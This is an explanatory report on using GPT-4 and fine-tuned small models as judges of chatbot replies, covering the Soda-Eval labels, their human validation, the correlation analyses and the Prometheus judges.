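In one conversation, Yasmine tells her wife that she is anxious about work because she may not find a new job that pays as much as her present one. When her wife asks why, Yasmine repeats this twice and, in between, says that her present job is secure but badly paid. GPT-4 reported a coherence issue and a repetition issue and scored the reply 2. The repetition is obvious, but whether she contradicts herself is more debatable, since someone can be unhappy with her pay and still doubt that another employer would match it.

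### Cleaning up the labels

GPT-4 flagged problems that weren't on the researchers' original list. In early trials it often flagged pronouns because of SODA's random names. If a character named Sarah is renamed Kevin but the other speaker still says "she", GPT-4 marks it as a mistake. It also flagged narrated actions and unsupported assumptions, such as a reply that treated two speakers as a couple. The researchers made each of these a separate type so that anyone using the data can filter them out.

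After the full run, the researchers replaced the remaining labels that weren't on the list with the closest type that was. Many issues under "other" described offensive or inappropriate replies, which they hadn't expected because SODA had already been filtered for safety. They added the antisocial type and had GPT-4 decide which issues belonged there. That left 142 issues under "other", which they checked by hand. They deleted 35% because nothing was wrong with the reply, and kept 38% as "other" because the conversation itself was malformed, for example with three speakers.

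The grading cost about $0.13 per conversation, or roughly one cent per reply, and about $1,300 in total. The researchers estimate that a person paid $15 an hour would cost $0.30 per reply. At that rate, human grading of the whole set would have cost nearly $37,000 and taken about 2,450 hours.

### Mostly top marks

GPT-4 found no issue in 74.6% of the replies. The most common faults were lack of coherence, at 6.9%, and lack of engagement, at 6.5%. The unengaging replies were mostly bland answers such as "ok" or "sure". Antisocial, non-textual and other issues each made up less than 0.5%.

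| GPT-4's score | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| 5 | 80.7% |
| 4 | about 5% |
| 3 | about 5% |
| 2 | 8.4% |
| 1 | about 1% |

More replies got the top score of 5 than had no issues listed, so GPT-4 gave a 5 to at least 6% of all replies despite listing an issue with them. It evidently treated some issues as too minor to lower the score.

Among the other scores, 2 is more common than 3 or 4. The issues in replies that got a 4 are mostly about engagement and assumptions, while those in replies that got a 1 or 2 are mostly about coherence and common sense. GPT-4 seems to have treated one serious mistake as enough for a 2, though not always. In another conversation, a boy asks Meriah for her baseball and says please, and she tells him he can't take things without asking. GPT-4 called this a coherence issue but gave the reply a 3.

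To agree with GPT-4, a small judge therefore has to find the one reply in five that isn't perfect and rate how serious its fault is. Low scores are rare for individual replies, but when Mendonça and colleagues gave each conversation the score of its worst reply, most conversations got a 2.

### Did people accept GPT-4's complaints?

Volunteers from the researchers' own laboratory checked GPT-4's work in two ways. In one task, three people judged whether GPT-4 had correctly identified the issues in each of 200 replies, or had been right to find none. On average they agreed with GPT-4 86% of the time, with individual rates ranging from 77% to 91%.

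The volunteers' average kappa with each other was only 0.359, but with answers this lopsided, that corresponds to agreement on about 85% of the replies if the answers are treated as yes or no. (Volunteers could also call a verdict partly correct.) They still disagreed often enough that one person's opinion of a GPT-4 label isn't very reliable.

The 86% also hides large differences between types of verdict. These are the results by majority vote:

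| GPT-4's verdict | Number in the sample | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| No issue | 61 | 92% |
| Coherence | 43 | 77% |
| Common sense | 16 | 73% |
| Repetition | 18 | 61% |
| Fluency, antisocial or non-textual | 12 | 100% |

GPT-4 did worst at judging the faults that modern chatbots actually have. The volunteers rejected about a quarter of the coherence and common-sense errors it flagged, usually because they saw no problem in the reply. They didn't check its judgments about engagement or assumptions, which the researchers consider subjective.

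The figure for repetition may understate how accurate GPT-4's labels were. The published instructions for the volunteers give the definition of assumption under "repetition" and the definition of repetition under "fluency". The volunteers may have worked out the intended meanings from the accompanying examples, but the mix-up could have led them to reject good labels.

Mendonça and colleagues argue that false alarms matter less than missed faults. That is reasonable if a person will check the flagged replies later, but this task measures missed faults poorly. It includes only 61 replies that GPT-4 had passed, and the majority found a fault in five of them, or 8%. If that rate held for all the replies GPT-4 passed, about 6% of the replies in Soda-Eval would contain a fault that GPT-4 missed, nearly as many as it flagged for coherence. With only five cases, this estimate is imprecise, and the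 true share of passed replies with a fault could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

Missed faults are a particular worry because the same version of GPT-4 overlooked ten of twelve incoherent conversations in the July study. Soda-Eval's prompt probably helps, since it has GPT-4 check each reply for specific faults instead of rating a whole conversation. Comparing the two prompts on the same conversations would show how much it helps.

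### Scores before and after seeing GPT-4's list

In the other task, five volunteers scored 100 replies from 1 to 5, seeing only the conversation. They then saw the issues GPT-4 had listed, but not its score, and could change their own scores. The first two rows below give the published Spearman correlations. The last two are approximations calculated from the first, using the same assumptions as for the USR grades.

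| | Before seeing the list | After |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer and the average of all five | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 and the average of all five | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| Two volunteers (calculated) | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| A sixth volunteer and the average of all five (calculated) | 0.60 | 0.78 |

GPT-4's 0.73 is a better result than the paper suggests by presenting it as similar to the agreement among people. The average in the first row includes each volunteer's own score, which raises the 0.75, but it doesn't include GPT-4's. A sixth person would probably have reached only about 0.60. With 100 replies, though, the 95% interval around GPT-4's 0.73 runs from about 0.62 to 0.81. The 0.73 may also be too high for Soda-Eval as a whole if this sample, like the one for the first task, had far more faulty replies than usual.

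The increase after the volunteers saw GPT-4's list is harder to interpret. They changed scores only where GPT-4 had reported an issue. Most changes lowered the score and brought it closer to GPT-4's, which the volunteers could not see. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that the list helped tired readers notice faults they had overlooked. Scores changed most on replies with coherence issues, which supports this view because those issues are the easiest to miss.

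The volunteers may also have been anchoring, or staying close to a suggestion because they saw it. The best evidence for this comes from a larger experiment by Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* They had 410 people label the themes of community conversations, such as vaccine hesitancy, with or without a model's suggestions. Most of the suggestions came from the same version of GPT-4 that graded Soda-Eval. People who saw them often adopted them, and the mix of labels changed significantly. When the researchers tested the model against those labels, it appeared to perform better than against labels people had chosen unaided.

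Such tasks often have several defensible answers, so an annotator who follows a suggestion isn't necessarily making a mistake. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) describes a project with a safeguard like Soda-Eval's, in which annotators saw the model's labels only after making their own judgement. The model found several examples that people had missed, including an Italian remark that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

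Planting false complaints would help separate real assistance from anchoring. *EduPanel* (2026) did this with experts who rated teaching videos. The experts revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI judgement, so the accuracy of the advice had little effect on how often they revised their ratings. But only 17% of the revisions after planted errors went in the wrong direction. A similar test with Soda-Eval's volunteers would have shown whether they also lowered their scores for faults that weren't there.

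Both explanations are probably partly right. The 0.73 is the better measure of GPT-4's agreement with people, because the volunteers gave those scores before seeing any of its output.

### Limits of the data

Mendonça and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-3.5's conversations can't represent everything people say to chatbots. When one character says something absurd, the other often carries on as if nothing happened, whereas a real person would probably object. The researchers consider this less serious for single replies, at least for the first faulty one. Later replies are harder to grade, and the volunteers had trouble with them too.

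The issue types suit SODA but may suit other chatbots less well. For example, they have no separate category for false facts. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso later added one in *MEDAL* (2025) and found that even the stronger chatbots they tested sometimes got facts wrong.

Because the labels come from GPT-4 alone, they also reflect its preferences. The researchers say that GPT-4 favours helpful, wordy replies, and that people might find some of the replies it marked down for engagement acceptable. A small model trained on these labels could learn to penalise a simple "ok" even where it is the natural answer.

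All the conversations are in English, and most of the volunteers were fluent but not native speakers. They were also language specialists who used generative models more than most people do, which the researchers say may have made them more inclined to agree with GPT-4.

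## 2024, how far small models agreed with GPT-4 off the shelf

Mendonça and colleagues set aside 12,237 replies graded by GPT-4, from about 1,000 conversations, to test how closely other models' scores followed GPT-4's. The best small models, used as released, reached a Pearson correlation of only 0.33. GPT-3.5, which many researchers were then using as a judge, did hardly any better.

### The test

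Mendonça and colleagues tested six small instruction-tuned models: Google's Flan-T5-xl, Alibaba's Qwen1.5 in three sizes, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Meta's Llama-3-8B. Each model read a conversation and a reply, then gave a score from 1 to 5 and a comment of at most 25 words. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same prompt and included UniEval, which gives scores without comments, as an older baseline.

The researchers tried prompts with zero to five graded examples and reported each model's best result.

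| Agreement with GPT-4 | Parameters | Spearman ρ | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniEval | 0.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 3 billion | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 billion | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 billion | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Phi-3-mini | 3.8 billion | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | not published | 0.30 | 0.34 |

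Flan-T5 surprisingly came last, although a Flan-T5 model of the same size had done well in the 2023 comparison by Huynh and colleagues. In that study, the score was calculated from the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Here the model had to write both a score and a comment, and it consistently failed to write the comment.

The small models also got less detailed instructions than GPT-4. GPT-4's prompt defined the types of issue and required it to list every issue before scoring. The prompt for the other models required only an overall score and a comment, so they had to infer what counted as a fault from the examples, if there were any. Wakaki and colleagues had shown how much a different prompt can change a judge's correlation, so some of the disagreement probably comes from the difference in instructions. The comparison between GPT-3.5 and the small models is fairer, since they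 all had the same prompt.

The replies are also hard to grade. With no examples in the prompt, Phi-3-mini's grades for single replies in the FED data had a Spearman correlation of 0.45 with people's grades, and Llama-3-8B's had a correlation of 0.50. Many of those replies came from Mitsuku, whose blunders are easy to spot. Small models can also do well when the question is narrower. In *Connecting the Dots* (2026), a judge only had to decide whether a model's answer to a question was correct. Qwen3-8B, a newer small model, matched the experts' verdicts 93% of the time, compared with 99% for GPT-4o.

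### What a correlation of 0.33 means

The square of Pearson's r is the share of the variance in one list of scores that can be accounted for by a straight-line prediction from the other. Phi-3-mini's r was 0.334, so its scores account for about 11% of the variance in GPT-4's.

The gain is even smaller in points on the five-point scale. GPT-4's scores average about 4.56, and guessing that average for every reply would give a typical error of 0.98 points (the standard deviation of GPT-4's scores). Predicting from Phi-3-mini's scores with the best-fitting straight line would reduce the error to 0.92 points.

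Even GPT-4 wouldn't reach a correlation of 1 with its own grades, because it generated them with some randomness. Zhang and colleagues found that repeated GPT-4 runs generally correlated above 0.65 with each other. Mendonça and colleagues didn't grade the Soda-Eval replies a second time, so the highest correlation a judge could reach on them is unknown. A second GPT-4 run with the short prompt would have shown how much of the disagreement comes from the prompt alone.

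**Margins of error.** If the replies were independent, the standard error of a correlation would be roughly

$$SE \approx \frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1-0.11}{\sqrt{12{,}237}} \approx 0.008$$

The replies aren't independent, because a confusing conversation may lead a judge to go wrong on several of its replies. If they were independent, the 95% interval around Phi-3-mini's 0.334 would run from about 0.32 to 0.35.

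Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows how much this can matter for a model's average score on a test. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10%. In the worst case for Soda-Eval, all the replies in a conversation would carry the same information, so the test would have only about 1,000 independent items and a standard error of about 0.028. The true standard error must lie between 0.008 and 0.028.

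Either way, the differences among the top three models are too small to rank them. Their Pearson correlations differ by at most 0.008, and the order depends on the measure. GPT-3.5 has the highest Pearson correlation, but Llama-3-8B has the highest Spearman correlation. Phi-3-mini's lead of almost 0.10 over Qwen1.5-4B is too large to be explained by sampling error, even in the worst case. The difference between Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B could be sampling error in that case, because it is only about 0.03 in Pearson's r, or twice the standard error of the difference if the replies were independent.

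Miller also recommends comparing two models item by item. Models tend to do worse on the same questions, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the noise. For correlations, a bootstrap over whole conversations could serve the same purpose. It might detect a difference between Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B, but a gap of 0.001 would hardly matter when choosing between them.

Reporting only the best of six prompt settings makes every prompted model look better than it is, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. If all six settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest result would exceed the true value by about 0.01 on average. But all six settings were tested on the same replies, so their errors are probably not independent and the bias is likely to be smaller.

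A researcher who has no GPT-4 grades can't tell which number of examples works best, and the wrong choice can make the results much worse, as Jia and colleagues had found with a small Falcon model. Mendonça and colleagues seem to have chosen the number using their test replies, though they could have chosen it using their validation replies and then reported its result on the test replies. Their text also gives Phi-3-mini's starting correlation as 0.2844, which matches neither figure in their table (0.2965 for Spearman and 0.3344 for Pearson). It may come from another prompt setting or an earlier draft.

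### Size or training

Within the Qwen family, agreement with GPT-4 rises with size, with most of the increase between 1.8 and 4 billion parameters. But Phi-3-mini agrees with GPT-4 much more than the slightly larger Qwen1.5-4B does, and as much as Llama-3-8B, which is twice its size. Mendonça and colleagues suggest that Phi-3 likely had better instruction data.

Instruction data may matter, but this test can't isolate its effect because the models differ in many other ways. According to the *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024), Microsoft first trained Phi-3-mini on 3.3 trillion tokens of heavily filtered web pages and text written by language models. The report attributes most of the model's ability to this stage. Microsoft then instruction-tuned the model and trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion tokens and its instruction-tuned version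 on more than 10 million human-annotated examples, but Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3* notes that the exact mix is unknown. Qwen announced its 1.5 models without saying how much text it had trained them on. If it trained the larger ones on more text, the trend within that family isn't purely an effect of size either.

A simpler explanation is that the better judges are more capable models. The table below compares the models' agreement with GPT-4 to their scores on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The Qwen team reported the Qwen scores, which are for versions without chat training, and Microsoft reported the others, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

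| | MMLU | GSM8K | Spearman ρ with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 39 | 22 | 0.10 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 47 | 38 | 0.12 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 56 | 57 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-8B | 67 | 77 | 0.30 |
| Phi-3-mini | 69 | 83 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 71 | 78 | 0.30 |

The three models that tie as judges also have similar scores on both tests, and the Qwen models rank in the same order in every column. On a separate test of common-sense questions, Microsoft reports scores between 79 and 80 for all of the top three. Six models are too few to show which ability matters for judging, but the ranking can be explained without anything specific to instruction data.

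The gap between Phi-3-mini and Qwen1.5-4B also remained after the researchers trained both on the same 85,876 replies graded by GPT-4. This suggests that Phi-3's advantage wasn't only that its instruction data had taught it to follow a grading prompt, since the shared training should then have narrowed the gap.

In a better-controlled test, researchers would train copies of one untuned model on different instruction data, as Wang and colleagues did with LLaMA-13B, and then have each copy grade the same replies.

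### Did Phi-3 learn GPT-4's taste?

Phi-3-mini may also agree with GPT-4 because it learned from GPT-4. Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) write in *Phi-4 Technical Report* that the earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4's capabilities, meaning they learned by imitating its output. If Phi-3-mini learned GPT-4's preferences along with its knowledge, its correlation with GPT-4 would overstate how good a judge it is.

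*Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text from the judge or a related model. The paper covers teacher models grading their students' writing, rather than agreement between two judges. Still, its finding suggests that a student picks up features that its teacher rates highly.

The comments on the Soda-Eval replies hint at the same thing. The researchers used BLEU-4, on a scale from 0 to 100, to measure how much wording each model's comments shared with GPT-4's. Phi-3-mini scored 21.6, Llama-3-8B 9.8 and GPT-3.5 2.1. Some of the overlap may come from the examples in the prompt, which show a model how to phrase a comment, and each model's best setting may have used a different number of examples.

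The scores give only weak evidence that Phi-3 learned GPT-4's preferences. If it had, it should compare less well with Llama-3-8B when people, rather than GPT-4, supply the grades. It does on the FED replies, where its Spearman correlation with the human grades is 0.45, compared with 0.50 for Llama-3-8B. But FED has fewer than 400 graded replies, so that difference could easily be noise. On the test set from DSTC10, the 2021 competition, Phi-3-mini is slightly ahead, at 0.33 compared with 0.31.

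### Which faults the models missed

A score can match GPT-4's for the wrong reason, so Mendonça and colleagues also read the comments that four of the models wrote about the 200 replies on which volunteers had checked GPT-4's labels. GPT-4 had found at least one issue in 139 of these replies and none in the other 61. Using GPT-4's labels as a guide, they counted a comment as valid if it was fluent and named every issue in the reply.

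The table gives the share of valid comments. The column for faultless replies is calculated from the published figures for faulty replies and for all 200, so it could be off by a few percentage points.

| | Faulty replies | All replies | Faultless replies (calculated) | Faulty replies, engagement excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 27% | 49% | 99% | 62% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 28% | 42% | 74% | 62% |
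| Llama-3-8B | 29% | 51% | 100% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 49% | 79% | 68% |

The small models fully explained what was wrong with just over a quarter of the faulty replies. GPT-3.5 scored 7 to 9 points higher, but with 139 replies that lead is within sampling error. The researchers report that the models usually noticed bad grammar and narrated actions, but often missed problems with engagement, coherence and common sense. A judge of modern chatbots most needs to catch errors of coherence and common sense.

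The researchers also write that all the models could recognise good replies. The calculated column supports this for Phi-3-mini and Llama-3-8B, which almost never criticised a reply that GPT-4 had found faultless. Qwen1.5-4B made invalid comments on about a quarter of the faultless replies, and GPT-3.5 on about a fifth. Qwen1.5-4B's false alarms may explain why its correlation is much lower than Phi-3-mini's, although the two models explained faulty replies equally well. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B have nearly the same correlation but make different mistakes, as GPT-3.5 seems to catch more faults and raise more false alarms.

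Phi-3-mini's share of valid comments rose from 27% to 62% when engagement was disregarded. The 27% is about 38 valid comments out of 139. GPT-4 had flagged 47 of the replies for engagement, and leaving those out would raise the share to at most 38 out of 92, or 41%. The 62% makes sense only if the researchers kept those replies and stopped requiring comments to mention engagement. Phi-3-mini could then find nothing wrong with a dull reply and still have its comment counted as valid, so the 62% doesn't show that it could explain most other faults.

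On that reading, a judge that never found fault could score up to 34% in the last column. Excluding the engagement replies, the three small models gave valid comments on roughly 41% to 44% of the faulty replies, and GPT-3.5 did so on about half.

The same arithmetic suggests that the small models caught almost none of the 47 engagement issues. That isn't very surprising, because their prompt, unlike GPT-4's, didn't describe a bland "ok" or "sure" as a fault. The researchers say GPT-3.5 did better on engagement because it is from the same family as GPT-4 and probably learned from similar data. But the figures imply that GPT-3.5 caught only a handful of these issues, too few to support much of an explanation.

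### How missed faults lower the correlation

Suppose GPT-4 grades 1,000 replies, giving 810 good ones a 5 and 190 faulty ones a 2. A small judge also gives all 810 good replies a 5 but catches only half of the faulty ones, so it gives 905 replies a 5 and 95 a 2. It agrees with GPT-4 on 90.5% of the replies.

When each judge uses only two scores, Pearson's and Spearman's formulas both reduce to

$$r = \frac{p_{both} - p_T\,p_J}{\sqrt{p_T(1-p_T)\;p_J(1-p_J)}}$$

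Here p_T is the share of replies that the teacher marks down, p_J is the share that the small judge marks down, and p_both is the share that both mark down. The numerator is 0.095 − 0.19 × 0.095, or 0.077, and the denominator is 0.115. So the correlation is 0.67, even though the judge marks down only replies that the teacher also marks down.

GPT-4's real scores also include some 1s, 3s and 4s, so which faults the judge misses matters a great deal. In the examples below, the judge gives the same score as GPT-4 when it catches a fault and a 5 when it misses one.

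| What the judge gets wrong | Exact matches with GPT-4 | Pearson r |
|---|---|---|
| Misses the mild faults, which GPT-4 scored 3 or 4 | 90% | 0.88 |
| Misses half of all faults, at random | 90% | 0.67 |
| Misses the serious faults, which GPT-4 scored 1 or 2 | 91% | 0.39 |
| Misses half at random and gives a 2 to 10% of the good replies | 82% | 0.37 |
| Misses 73% at random and gives a 2 to 3% of the good replies | 84% | 0.33 |

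The top three judges each miss about half of the faults and match GPT-4 about equally often, but their correlations range from 0.39 to 0.88. Pearson's formula gives more weight to large differences, such as a 5 where GPT-4 gave a 2. Small models often miss the coherence and common-sense problems behind most of GPT-4's 1s and 2s, so their correlations are lower than one would expect from the number of faults they miss.

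False alarms add up because there are so many good replies. If a judge wrongly marks down 10% of the good replies, it raises 81 false alarms per 1,000 total replies, nearly as many as the about 96 faults it catches.

The last row comes close to Phi-3-mini's results, with 27% of faults caught and a correlation of 0.33. The row is only an illustration, since a model can lower a score without explaining why, or mention a fault and still give a 5. If a developer used such a judge to find the replies that GPT-4 would consider flawed among 1,000, it would flag 76, including 24 with no faults by GPT-4's standard, and miss 141 flawed ones.

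## 2023 to 2025, training small models on a teacher's grades

Without further training, the best small models had a Spearman correlation of only 0.30 with GPT-4 on Soda-Eval. Phi-3-mini reached 0.59 after training on GPT-4's grades. The gain from training was much smaller on different conversations graded by people.

### From a teacher's grades to a trained judge

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, describe the usual procedure. Researchers collect texts with a teacher's verdicts on them, fix a prompt format, and train a small model to answer that prompt the way the teacher did. Mendonça and colleagues did this with Soda-Eval as follows:

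1. They divided the graded conversations into parts for training, validation and testing. All the replies from one conversation went into the same part, so no test conversation appeared in training.
2. They paired each reply and its context with GPT-4's score and short comment. For the haircut reply, the answer to learn was a 2 and "The response contains a logical error regarding haircuts."
3. They trained each model to write that score and comment, going through the training replies three times.
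4. They had the trained models grade the test replies and correlated the scores with GPT-4's.

Step 3 adjusts the model to reduce

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid c, r, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of GPT-4's score and comment. L falls as the model gives a higher probability to what GPT-4 wrote. The formula doesn't treat a 4 as closer to a 5 than a 1 is. The score is also a single token among perhaps thirty, so most of the training goes into the wording of the comment.

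The researchers used LoRA, a method that keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small addition to them. A language model stores most of its parameters in large tables of numbers. With this study's settings, LoRA replaces a table W with W + 4BA, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows. If W has 3,000 rows and 3,000 columns, it holds 9 million numbers, while B and A together hold 48,000. One graphics card was enough to train each judge.

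### Agreement after training

| Agreement with GPT-4 | Spearman ρ, off the shelf | Spearman ρ, trained | Pearson r, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-xl (3 billion) | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.23 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

(The paper's text calls Phi-3-mini's 0.5938 a Pearson correlation, but its table lists that figure as Spearman and gives 0.6289 for Pearson.)

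After training, Phi-3-mini's scores account for about 40% of the variance in GPT-4's, up from 11%. Predicting GPT-4's scores from Phi-3-mini's would leave a typical error of 0.76 points, compared with 0.92 before training and 0.98 for always guessing GPT-4's average score.

After training, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed with GPT-4 more closely than GPT-3.5 did, and more closely than off-the-shelf Llama-3-8B, which is 16 times its size. If the only goal is to reproduce GPT-4's grades on conversations like these, training data therefore matters more than model size.

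Part of the gain probably comes from learning what counts as a fault, which the short prompt given to the untrained models did not specify. Giving those models GPT-4's full prompt would have shown how much of the gain a better prompt could produce.

Size still mattered after training. Within the Qwen family, ρ rose from 0.36 at half a billion parameters to 0.49 at 4 billion. Jia and colleagues had found almost no effect of size once they trained models on customers' ratings, but their smallest model had 7 billion parameters.

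Phi-3-mini beat Llama-3-8B by 0.07 with half the parameters. Phi-3 had probably already learned from GPT-4's output, which may have helped it imitate GPT-4. But Mendonça and colleagues trained each model only once, all with the same learning rate, which may have suited Phi-3 better.

### Comments and false alarms

The researchers also checked the trained models' comments on the same 200 replies. Each cell below gives the share of valid comments before and after training. The figures for faultless replies are again approximate.

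| | Faulty replies | Faultless replies (calculated) | Faulty replies, engagement excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 27% → 49% | 99% → 98% | 62% → 77% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 28% → 41% | 74% → 100% | 62% → 68% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29% → 40% | 100% → 96% | 64% → 69% |

Phi-3-mini improved most at finding faults, though it still didn't fully explain the faults in half of the faulty replies. Qwen's false alarms, which had probably lowered its correlation, almost disappeared.

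The figures in the last column are again too high, because saying nothing about a dull reply counts as valid. Excluding the 47 replies that GPT-4 flagged for engagement raises Phi-3-mini's share of valid comments from about 41% to about 65% and puts the other two models at just over half.

Mendonça and colleagues take the gain on engagement as a sign that the models learned their teacher's subjective taste. But by the same arithmetic, each trained model seems to have noticed only seven to ten of the 47 engagement faults, so the models can't have learned much of that taste.

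Similarity to GPT-4's wording was a poor measure of a comment's quality. After training, Llama-3-8B's comments matched GPT-4's wording more closely than Phi-3-mini's did (BLEU-4 scores of 40 versus 36) but explained fewer of the faults.

### Older chatbots and human graders

To see whether the training helped on other data, the researchers ran the same judges on the FED replies and the Topical-Chat part of the DSTC10 test set, both of which people had graded.

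| Spearman ρ with people | FED | DSTC10 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.32 → 0.38 | 0.21 → 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.50 → 0.45 | 0.31 → 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, off the shelf | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, off the shelf | 0.59 | 0.41 |

Training raised Phi-3-mini's agreement with GPT-4 by 0.30 on Soda-Eval, but its agreement with people rose by only 0.04 and 0.02 on the two sets here. Those gains closed about a third of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo on each set. Phi-3-mini's Pearson correlation on FED fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.51, and Llama-3-8B got worse on FED by both measures. FED is small enough that any single change on it could be noise, but no gain in the table is close to those on Soda-Eval.

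The paper suggests that the older chatbots and different grading guidelines explain much of the drop in gains. That is plausible, since training a judge to catch subtle contradictions helps little when an older chatbot such as Mitsuku changes the subject. But the test changed both the conversations and the graders, so the models may also have learned preferences of GPT-4's that people don't share.

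The researchers already had the data to separate the two explanations. Volunteers had scored 100 Soda-Eval replies before seeing GPT-4's list of issues. Comparing those scores with each judge's scores from before and after training would have shown whether copying GPT-4 brought the judges closer to people on the same kind of conversation. The paper doesn't report this comparison.

### Bad answers written to order

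A teacher model can also write the examples instead of grading existing replies. Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie did this in 2024 for ECoh, a judge that assesses only the coherence of replies, in several languages. They report that a closed model wrote coherent replies and incoherent ones meant to mislead, and a smaller open model learned from both to give a verdict with an explanation. This method produces plenty of bad examples, which are scarce in real chats with modern chatbots, but deliberate faults may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

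Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) had done the same in *Prometheus* for answers to requests of every kind. They wanted a judge that could apply any criterion a user wrote down, such as whether an answer is formal enough to send to a boss. They wrote 50 rubrics, each describing what earns each mark from 1 to 5, and GPT-4 expanded these to 1,000. GPT-4 then wrote 20 requests for each rubric and, for each request, one answer deserving each of the five marks, with feedback explaining the mark. The resulting 100,000 examples are split evenly across the five marks, whereas most examples in Soda-Eval have top marks.

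The researchers trained Llama-2-Chat on these examples, in its 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions, to write the feedback first and then the mark.

| Pearson r with GPT-4's marks | Prometheus's own test set, new rubrics | Vicuna Bench | MT-Bench | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-13B, untrained | 0.45 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.27 |
| Prometheus-13B | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
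| GPT-4, asked again | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.84 |

Prometheus appears to beat GPT-4 on Prometheus's own test set because GPT-4 wrote each answer there to match a target score, and that target counts as the correct mark. A judge that has seen 100,000 such answers can learn what GPT-4's answers for a score of 3 look like. The other three sets contain real answers from chatbots such as Vicuna and GPT-3.5, which GPT-4 graded afterwards. On those sets, Prometheus agreed with GPT-4's grades clearly more than the model it started from did, but far less than repeated GPT-4 runs agreed with each other.

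Prometheus's agreement with people looks much better. On 45 answers, its marks had a Pearson correlation of 0.90 with human marks, against 0.88 for GPT-4 and 0.39 for GPT-3.5. The 95% interval around the 0.90 runs from about 0.82 to 0.94, so Prometheus and GPT-4 are level. The sample left out coding and maths and included answers written to deserve particular marks, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. People preferred Prometheus's feedback to GPT-4's in 59% of comparisons. They rejected Prometheus's feedback mainly for being too critical, and GPT-4's more often for being too general.

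A more serious limitation for chatbot replies is that Prometheus needs a reference answer to compare with the reply it grades, and small talk rarely has one. The 7-billion-parameter version had a correlation of 0.46 on Vicuna Bench, while versions trained without the reference answer or without the rubric reached about 0.35. Training without written feedback lowered the correlation only to 0.41 on Vicuna Bench, but on the researchers' own test with new rubrics, it fell from 0.85 to 0.67.

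### Averaging two judges

The first Prometheus learned only to mark single answers. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, wanted one judge that could also choose the better of two. They rearranged the old examples into 200,000 pairs and had GPT-4 write a comparison for each. They then trained one copy of Mistral-7B on single marks and another on pairs, and combined the parameters of the two. In its simplest form, the combination is a weighted average:

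$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{marks}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pairs}}$$

The released judge uses a variant of this formula.

| Pearson r | GPT-4, Vicuna Bench | GPT-4, MT-Bench | GPT-4, FLASK | People, FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Prometheus-13B | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Prometheus 2, 7B | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
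| GPT-4 | | | | 0.68 |

On FLASK, training raised the judge's correlations with people and with GPT-4 by 0.17 each. That is far better than the transfer from Soda-Eval, and it put a 7-billion-parameter judge almost level with Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model. The reason may be that the judge was trained on a thousand rubrics instead of one. But its prompt also included a reference answer, which the Soda-Eval judges didn't have.

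Combining the two copies helped more than training one model on both tasks. The combined judge's average correlation with GPT-4 on the three sets was about 0.61, compared with 0.54 for the copy trained only on marks and 0.49 for joint training. (One table lists the combined judge's average as 0.62, apparently because it repeats a larger model's FLASK figure.) Combining two copies that had both learned single marks gave only 0.52, so the benefit didn't come from averaging alone. The researchers say they can't fully explain why combining the copies works.

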